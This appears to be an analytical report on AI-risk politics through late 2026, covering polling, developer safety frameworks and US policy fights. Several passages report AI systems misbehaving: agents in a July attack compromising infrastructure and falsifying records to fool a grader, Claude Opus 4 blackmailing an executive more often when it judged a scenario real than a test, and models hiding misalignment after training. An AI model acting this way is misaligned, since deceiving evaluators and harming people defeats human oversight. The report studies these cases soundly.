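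Any effect of the attack on public opinion is hard to find, because most Americans were already worried. In May 2026, two months before the attack, over 70% told Economist/YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly (Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, 2026). In October, 64% told a different pollster, AP-NORC, that it was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Quinnipiac University asked about AI's effect on daily life both before and after the attack. In March, 55% expected more harm than good (Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). In September, 53% did, a difference too small to mean much (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

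In the September poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents. When offered four policies for AI companies, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until someone can evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found very few people who wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Results also depend on how the question is worded. In a poll for Politico, reported by Kommersant, 48% favoured suspending development of advanced AI and 31% favoured continuing. None of these polls shows majority support for the indefinite halt that the pessimistic scenario would require.

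### Warnings as advertising

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, the people giving the warnings. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still help sell the product, whether or not the speaker intends it to. AI companies have raised enormous sums by promising a very powerful technology, and a customer may reason that software capable of ending civilization can also handle routine office tasks.

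*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to suspicions that companies warn of extinction to hype their products, to distract from present harms, or to get regulations that shut out smaller rivals. It calls all three claims clearly false. It cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

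This is good evidence that the leaders did not invent their fears to sell software, but weaker evidence that the fears never helped them commercially. Three months after that warning, Altman proposed an AI laboratory to Musk, whose lawyers now say that Altman used Musk's fear of AI to get money. Serazio's claim about the effect of warnings could still be true even if every speaker is sincere. The researchers don't all agree, either. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with two prominent worriers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says he isn't worried, though he too runs an AI company.

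Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. The experiments also suggest that headlines can raise concern without a demonstration of the danger.

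A warning is more credible when the speaker loses something by giving it. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a developer believes its model is dangerous, and that a developer that believes this would say so 80% of the time. If one that doesn't believe it would give the same warning 60% of the time, because warnings attract investors, hearing the warning should raise your estimate only to 57%. If warnings instead drive away business, and a developer that doesn't believe its model is dangerous would give one only 10% of the time, your estimate should rise to 89%.

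By this standard, developers risk little by saying in general terms that AI may destroy humanity, since this implies that their technology is immensely powerful without admitting a defect in any current product. Anthropic risked more by reporting that Claude was among the models most prone to blackmail. OpenAI also took a risk by admitting that staff saw the warning signs in May, although it had less to lose once Hugging Face had gone to the authorities. Amodei's call for a slowdown falls in between. Slower progress could reduce Anthropic's revenue, but he says a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

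A costly warning can still be mistaken, so it helps if outsiders can check the evidence. Rajamanoharan and Nanda could challenge Palisade's interpretation because they could run similar tests. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for the July attack. The company quarantined the main model, and Wijk and colleagues could not question it. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They stand by their conclusions, but say that knowing their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgement calls.

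### When dangerous systems look safe

Even perfect publicity would not help if the danger stayed invisible until it was too late. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that this might happen, and added that signs of the worst scenarios could be "sudden and hard to spot". The danger may stay hidden because a failure requires an ability that weaker models lack, such as planning over months, or because a model that already has the ability behaves well when it can tell it is being tested.

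Researchers have seen early signs of models behaving better when they think they are being tested. In one version of a blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. Safety training can also hide a problem. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model that had learned to cheat standard training with human feedback on chat-like conversations, it behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

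Good test results are therefore weak evidence against the pessimistic scenario. Suppose you give that scenario a 20% chance. If models would pass today's tests 95% of the time in easier scenarios and 90% of the time in the pessimistic one, a pass should lower your estimate only to about 19%. Bad results are more informative, but someone who expects to see them before a catastrophe is assuming that the danger will be detectable early.

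Building frontier systems also produces reassuring evidence. Developers publish safety tests with their major models, and a good result can persuade a board or a government that the next model is safe to build. If dangerous models pass most tests until late, years of published results could leave decision-makers more confident than if they had seen none. A company that then tried to sound the alarm would have to overcome the confidence its own results had helped create.

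The July attack left an unusually clear record because the agents wrote down what they were doing and showed no interest in hiding their reasoning. Many did want to falsify the records of their actions, and their techniques for fooling the grader altered some of the records that human investigators later read. More capable agents that set out to fool people could leave much less evidence.

### From misbehaviour to a case for halting

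Even clear evidence of misbehaviour shows only that a particular training method failed to make a particular model behave. Several failures had partial remedies. Anti-scheming training made o3's covert actions much rarer, and OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Someone who thinks alignment is hard but solvable can read these results as ordinary engineering progress. A pessimist worries that the remedies may have removed only the behaviour that the test measured and left its cause in place. After the July attack, researchers warned that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

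Anthropic expected that in the pessimistic scenario, where alignment is insoluble, the failure of its safety techniques would be a key sign of this. But those techniques would also fail if a working one were still 20 years away. Experiments on models therefore cannot easily distinguish the pessimistic scenario from the near-pessimistic one, where alignment is solvable but not in time. A mathematical proof that alignment is insoluble might, if its assumptions fitted real systems, but nobody needs a frontier model to write one.

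Governments could decide whether to halt development without knowing whether alignment is solvable, but they would need to know whether safety methods were falling behind. If developers published their predictions of how each new model would fail, and these predictions kept missing serious failures, that would be a reason to stop in either case.

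## Do one developer's safety practices spread to the others?

A government could require every developer to publish its predictions and failures. Amodei believes a careful company can also change how its rivals behave without any law, by competing with them. In November 2026 he described this "race to the top" as the theory that led to Anthropic's founding, and said such a company could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it did not exist.

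### How the race to the top works

Amodei says Anthropic influences other developers partly by publishing safety methods and analyses of risk that help the public oversee the industry, but he says more about hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

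Anyone can publish a safety method or a risk analysis, and universities do both, but pressure through hiring and sales comes from a company that competes for the same staff and customers. That pressure is therefore the best reason the race to the top gives for building frontier AI, though it also has the weakest evidence. Amodei reports his own impressions and does not name a practice that spread this way or a company that adopted one. Zvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would mislead the other company about what recruits want.

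Competition can reward only the safety practices that outsiders can see. The Future of Life Institute does not grade companies on how much they spend protecting their models' weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose the amount. Job candidates are unlikely to know much more.

Amodei says the race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, which has more power to raise its rivals' standards, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

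In a footnote he adds that a company behind the leader can still start a race to the top, with less effect. Anthropic's best example supports him. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the capabilities index when Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, so whatever influence the framework had did not depend on Anthropic being in the lead.

### How one framework became twelve

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help people create biological weapons, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, before going further. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail and left the later ones largely undefined.

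OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Google DeepMind published its own framework on 17 May 2024, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Later that month, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, agreeing to test their models for severe risks and reduce those risks. Only three of them, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already released detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies later joined the commitments, and twelve had published frameworks by December 2025.

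This order of events fits the theory that Anthropic influenced the others. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists two documents from Anthropic and one from OpenAI among the work that informed the framework. This is good evidence that the companies read each other's policies, but weaker evidence about why Google DeepMind wrote its first version two years earlier.

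The footnote also lists work by METR, the British government and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. METR, which trains no frontier models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the concept of these policies in 2023. It has since drafted example policies and offered to help companies with theirs. The research organisation RAND defined the security levels that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to. Frameworks could therefore look alike because companies took advice from the same outsiders.

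Anthropic's main contribution was to go first, which showed that a developer could adopt such a policy and still compete. METR could not have shown this without a frontier developer willing to try the idea, but an existing company could have volunteered instead of Anthropic. OpenAI published its framework only three months later, so its staff may have started work on it before they saw Anthropic's.

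Governments were another common cause. Google DeepMind published its framework just before a summit where governments were seeking such commitments. But eight of the twenty companies that signed had still not published a framework for severe risks by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) among the eight, while IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices.

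No Chinese company was among the twelve, although Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek had models close to the frontier by September 2026. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary commitments partly because they work under binding national rules. Even so, after six years of the "race to the top", three of the seven companies closest to Anthropic had not adopted its best-known practice.

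The frameworks that did spread varied in content. METR found that all twelve included safeguards on how models are released, but only eight, not including xAI's, set conditions for halting development. Cohere's covered malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, but contained little on catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision. They gave its framework a D and Anthropic's a B-.

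### From company policy to law

California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, requires large developers to report certain safety incidents and to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached.

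Developers' influence on regulation is easier to see than their influence on each other. They had been publishing capability thresholds and matching safeguards for two years before California required them. Passages from SB 53 and the European code closely resemble the company policies in METR's side-by-side comparison. Williams and Freund say the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for all three sets of rules. Anthropic (2026) claims only that the principles behind the frameworks, including those in its own policy, "helped to inform" early AI policy.

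Laws can influence a company that does not care what recruits think of it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. That helps safety, but it makes the race to the top harder to measure, because the deadlines explain these changes better than Anthropic's example does.

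SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, but it leaves much of the content to the developer, which can also revise it. Anthropic has often revised its voluntary policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions between February and May 2026, and a fifth after that.

Some developers have also put their legal compliance and their voluntary commitments in separate documents. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules in May 2026, while its Preparedness Framework continued to cover practices beyond those rules. Google DeepMind kept a single document. In the post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI team member tentatively welcomes that choice and calls the other companies' separation unnecessary.

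Zvi takes Anthropic's two documents as a sign that companies will write one submission for the law and another "for real" when it suits them. A separate legal document may also make it easier for companies to weaken their more ambitious promises without breaking the law. OpenAI published its version a few months after Anthropic, so this practice could have spread from Anthropic to OpenAI, as the original frameworks could have.

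Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires independent audits. The Future of Life Institute's panel thinks such laws will have an effect only if governments enforce them rigorously and do not let companies treat them as a formality.

### What Anthropic thinks its policy achieved

Anthropic reviewed its original hopes for the Responsible Scaling Policy when it announced version 3.0 in February 2026. It had wanted its own staff to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, and other companies to write similar policies. It had also expected the policy's thresholds to help create agreement about risk. When a model crossed one, Anthropic would add the safeguards itself and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. By the time models reached the highest levels, it had hoped governments would be ready to help with safeguards that no company could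 manage alone.

The company thinks the first two hopes came true. It developed filters for dangerous questions and answers to meet its third safety level, has used them since May 2025, and found the cost of that level's safeguards reasonable. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. That description fits OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months.

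Anthropic also credits its policy with encouraging other developers to use similar filters for biological weapons. But Help Net Security reports that OpenAI tightened its approach in 2025 when its own models began to show advanced biology capabilities. Companies whose models develop similar dangerous capabilities at about the same time may adopt similar safeguards without copying each other.

The other hopes mostly failed. Anthropic found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests do not prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic has a weak case for asking rivals to act when it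 is this unsure about its own models.

Governments moved slowly too, and American politics shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards in the old policy also looked impossible for one company to provide. RAND's highest level of security is meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights. RAND calls it "currently not possible" and expects that developers would need help from national security agencies. Anthropic therefore turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

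Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this assessment. But the assessment counts other companies' frameworks as a success for Anthropic's policy without considering METR's part or whether those companies would have acted anyway. The successes it lists also come from the levels where safeguards were practical. The race to the top has not yet led a rival to copy a safeguard that would make it lose its place at the frontier.

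### How safeguards loosen

The three leading developers have all adopted escape clauses that let them consider what their rivals do. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's clause grew. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports OpenAI's clause, and Google DeepMind's is in its current framework.

| Date of framework | Developer | How rivals' behaviour can affect its safeguards |
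|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | It may loosen restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It may lower safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It may adjust requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not rise |
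| February 2026 | Anthropic | It starts from a lower level and adds stronger safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | It may judge that releasing a model adds little risk if similarly capable public models have few protections |

OpenAI added its clause six months after Anthropic widened its own. In March 2026 Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's latest changes as an excuse to weaken their commitments. By July, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

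The loosening also has common causes, since every developer faces the same competitors and METR has offered suggested wording for escape clauses. The evidence that Anthropic helped loosen other frameworks is therefore much like the evidence that it helped create them. Both consist of a suggestive order of events, similar wording and the opinion of informed observers. If that is enough to credit Anthropic with the spread of frameworks, it is also enough to suggest that the company may share the blame for weakening them.

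Developers can also loosen their safeguards without admiring or imitating a less careful rival. Suppose three equally capable developers have safeguards that we could score at 9, 7 and 3 out of 10. If each may drop to the level of its weakest rival, the first two may both drop to 3. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise limits this effect, but a developer can satisfy it by arguing that the danger already exists elsewhere.

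Anthropic's new policy also makes a promise in the other direction. If the company has strong evidence that a competitor uses more effective safeguards, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable. In the example, a developer at 7 that made this promise would try to reach 9. Williams and Freund think the promise supports a race to the top and want other companies to copy it. But because of the cost condition, if every developer adopted both kinds of clause, cheap safeguards would tend to rise towards the best in the industry while expensive ones would tend to fall towards the worst.

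Developers have tightened their frameworks too, often for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's example. Two months after Anthropic loosened its policy, Google DeepMind added thresholds that trigger action before a risk becomes severe and strengthened its security against employees who might steal or tamper with a model. OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk in the same version of its framework that contained the escape clause (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). In that version, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks, whereas Google DeepMind covered harmful manipulation in the framework it published five months later. If developers were simply following each other, they would not have moved in opposite directions on the same danger.

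In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting its framework again and imposing tougher safeguards during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said the changes were part of a wider tightening as its models grew more capable. OpenAI did not cite a rival's safety practices as a reason for the changes.

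The Future of Life Institute's grades, a rough measure of the overall trend, do not suggest that other developers are catching up with the most careful one. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, only Meta improved, from D to D+. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba kept the same grades. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, narrowly missing a C+, and Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek also fell.

The grades cover only about half a year, however. The summer edition also added two measures, on companies' responses to serious incidents and on military use, and the panel gained a member. For the first time, xAI did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered its grade for reasons unrelated to how it builds AI. The grades are better evidence that the race to the top was weak in this period than that it had reversed.

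### Model specifications and risk reports

Model specifications have had fewer sponsors than safety frameworks, which had help from METR, a summit and several legislatures. In a model specification, a developer describes how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic calls its version a constitution, and OpenAI's is the Model Spec. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and care. OpenAI now asks its models to understand what people intend and value instead of following instructions literally.

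CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the updated guidelines echo Anthropic's approach and that they followed scrutiny of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may have borrowed from Anthropic, learned from its own accident, or both.

Publishing a specification has not become common practice. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the nine companies it assessed, had published one. Anthropic had also published its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives models in its products. xAI had released some of its prompts but no specification, and the other six companies had released neither. Publishing a specification costs far less than protecting a model from foreign spies, so a low cost is evidently not enough to make rivals adopt a practice.

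A law could again extend a practice that competition had begun to spread. In October 2025 Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposed that Congress require developers of widely used models to publish their specifications, with an annex on how they change their models for children. In return, states would lose the power to pass several kinds of AI law for three years.

Risk reports are more promising. They go beyond a model's test results to assess how dangerous it is with its safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing one every three to six months. Zvi has valued the reports he has seen from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google, because they often reveal things that embarrass the companies or alarm everyone else. But Google DeepMind's April framework contained no commitment like Anthropic's.

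Williams and Freund point out that SB 53 and the European code already expect developers to provide much of the same information to regulators. Zvi supports requiring risk reports and having independent auditors check them, but he does not see how to write a rule that xAI or Meta could not easily game. The reports he admires were useful because the companies were fairly candid, which is difficult to copy from a rival or require by law.

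### Whether a low standard is worth spreading

Zvi's main objection would apply even if safety practices spread quickly. He argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top on safety, and that this draws other companies into both races. They build faster, and in return they move towards a safety standard that he considers "still woefully inadequate". He adds that a company does not have to lead on capability to lead on safety, since Amodei admits the race to the top can work from second place.

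A defender of Anthropic can reply that some standard is better than none. Without the early frameworks, legislators would have had less to turn into law, and employees and journalists fewer promises to hold companies to. A poor standard can also improve. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the company's 2025 version "totally inadequate", especially on misalignment, but "clearly better" than the original. The new version covered the danger from misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally, whereas the old one had a single frustrating sentence on alignment.

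This reply works if the alternative to Anthropic's involvement is the same race with no standards, but Zvi's alternative is a slower race. Suppose frontier AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe if developers have no shared standards, and Anthropic's example reduces this to 25%. If the race would have been slower without Anthropic, and researchers could have used the extra time to reduce the risk to 22%, then Anthropic's involvement made the risk three percentage points higher, even though its standard was better than none.

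The outcome therefore depends on how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals. Its direct effect on the frontier looks small, but its effect on investment and other companies' ambitions could be much larger, and nobody has measured it. The safety benefit is also uncertain, because METR and governments would probably have spread some of the same practices without Anthropic.

A low standard can also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused companies of "safety-washing", or promoting their products as safer than the alternatives when they are only marginally safer against the largest risks. Even the companies with the most detailed policies got poor grades for existential safety, but a legislator who sees that every major American developer has a framework might reasonably assume that the frameworks would stop a dangerous model.

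The safeguards that matter most for the largest risks may be the hardest to spread by example. Google DeepMind writes that some of its own safeguards would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". If one developer secures a dangerous model and another lets someone steal an equally dangerous one, the first developer's precautions achieve little. These safeguards require even the least willing company to take part, and that company is the least likely to follow Anthropic's example.

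## Does building frontier AI buy influence over policy?

If some safeguards work only when every developer adopts them, someone, usually a government, has to make unwilling developers comply. The argument is that governments listen to a company more if it builds frontier AI, and that the company can use this influence to ask for rules that bind everyone.

Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a big part of Anthropic's stated strategy has for years been the idea that leading on AI gets a company "a seat at the table in Washington". Anthropic puts this more mildly in *Claude's Constitution*, and Altman had an early version of the idea in 2015, before OpenAI existed. Both companies claimed only that being at the frontier helps a developer be heard, not that it is necessary.

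Building frontier AI plausibly helps a company influence policy. A developer knows about models it has not released, can tell legislators what a safeguard costs, and has money to spend on lobbying. But a government that invites a company to speak may not believe it, and may not do what it asks even if it does. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable models. The senators received him warmly, and one asked whether he would be qualified to run the agency. More than three years later, Congress had still not passed a federal AI law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

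### SB 1047

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and answer to the state's attorney general if they fell short.

That July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Its requested changes included dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. He made several of them. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Musk supported it, although it would have covered xAI. Newsom vetoed it in September.

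A legislator rewrote his bill partly to meet Anthropic's objections, but the changes weakened it, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. If building frontier AI gives a company influence, it also gives that company's rivals influence, and most of them used theirs against this bill.

### The fight over state laws

OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to shield developers from state AI laws. A few months later, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of those laws, without putting federal safety rules in their place. Amodei says he publicly fought the ban, in a November 2026 essay quoted by Zvi. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic can take little credit for that, because the margin was so large and governors and attorneys general from both parties also opposed the ban.

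The idea returned in December 2025, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a proposal to pre-empt state laws without creating a new regulator. In June 2026 members of both parties proposed a bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That summer Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a competing bill, the FRONTIER Act.

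That June, Anthropic wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's later draft bill raised the question of how strong a federal law had to be to meet that condition.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The defence department was Anthropic's customer as well as its regulator, so Anthropic had something it could withhold. In early 2026 the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

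Anthropic sued, and the early rulings were mixed. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. In June the government went beyond canceling contracts and forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports.

A supplier has the most leverage when the customer cannot go elsewhere. The replacement argument assumes that rivals are close behind, and if they are, a government can usually find another supplier. Anthropic's refusal kept it from taking part in uses it objected to and drew public attention to the issue, but did not change what the department wanted. The dispute also gave the company a reason to fear officials with broad powers over AI developers.

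### The call to pace the frontier

The employees' open letter of July 2026 asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI. On 12 September, Amodei published his company's plan. The first step was embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast unchecked progress could go. Amodei said some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

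The legal obstacle is antitrust law. A promise between competitors to slow down can look like an agreement to restrict output, which the Sherman Act forbids. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let rival developers discuss limits. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of Amodei's plan within hours.

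David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, responded "go ahead". In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI hold a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down without a waiver or anyone's permission. He thought they had commercial reasons to slow down anyway, because they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers want predictable products. If they held out for their preferred regulations, he would see it as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

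Sacks has a point, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors but does not stop a company from slowing down by itself. A company that did so would lose its place, however. Anthropic led OpenAI by about three weeks on the capabilities index in September, so even a short delay could have ended its lead. A rule binding both companies would preserve their relative positions. This makes the request for government help reasonable, although it also means that a company gives up less by supporting such a rule than it appears to.

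Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto, an AI commentator, reports that the Chinese side also objected, calling the proposal a "Cold War playbook". He quotes the state newspaper *Global Times*, which described it as a plan to protect American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance. Altman and Amodei made their case to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Washington set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents when Xi Jinping visited that month. Amodei welcomed the hotline, but it does not limit what either country builds.

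### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Under the accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the safeguards, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the whole system. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement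 names no common auditor and no single testing method.

Within seven months, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had gone from opposing the administration to taking part in its discussions. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Both could accept outside evaluation partly because the accord left so much open. Amodei had wanted evaluators to have access like an employee's, but the accord required only some outside evaluator and did not slow anyone down.

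Amodei's essay probably helped put outside evaluation on the agenda, since the accord came 17 days later. But the attack on Hugging Face had already embarrassed the industry, and auditing appeared in the federal bill that House Democrats rejected in June. The administration refused limits on pace, the newest part of his plan.

### A draft bill and five principles

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill among lawmakers. Anthropic said the bill put a framework it had released in June into legal language. That same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for binding rules modelled on aviation safety, with mandatory tests and government power to block dangerous models.

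Safety advocates disliked Anthropic's leaked draft bill, mostly because it set a high bar for blocking a model and would have overridden some state laws. Hashim thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes the company as "on the defensive". Zvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, also objected to the timing, because the bill could have let the outgoing Republican Congress override state laws in its last weeks.

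Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He still found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two important ways: regulators could write few rules of their own, and the power to shut down a model in an emergency was narrower. But he thought someone who took safety seriously might choose limits like these if they feared that a president would use the powers against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to fear this. The draft also gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act did.

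Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Zvi, quotes his post, in which he promised to revise the section on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. People without frontier models had changed Anthropic's position in four days, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) was reporting the change by 20 October.

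On 30 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation that went much further than the draft bill of six weeks earlier. They were risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and limits on the industry's overall pace. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists the principles, and *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (InfoCom, 2026) gives the proposed length of the waiting period.

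| Question | Draft bill, October 2026 | Principles, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When could the government block a model? | Only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | When a model presents an unacceptable risk to the public, including during internal training |
| Who would decide? | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |
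| What would evaluators do? | Assess developers periodically and report imminent risks within 72 hours | Work inside developers with roughly an employee's access |
| What could states do? | Keep some powers, while federal law overrode others | Go further than federal law in most areas |
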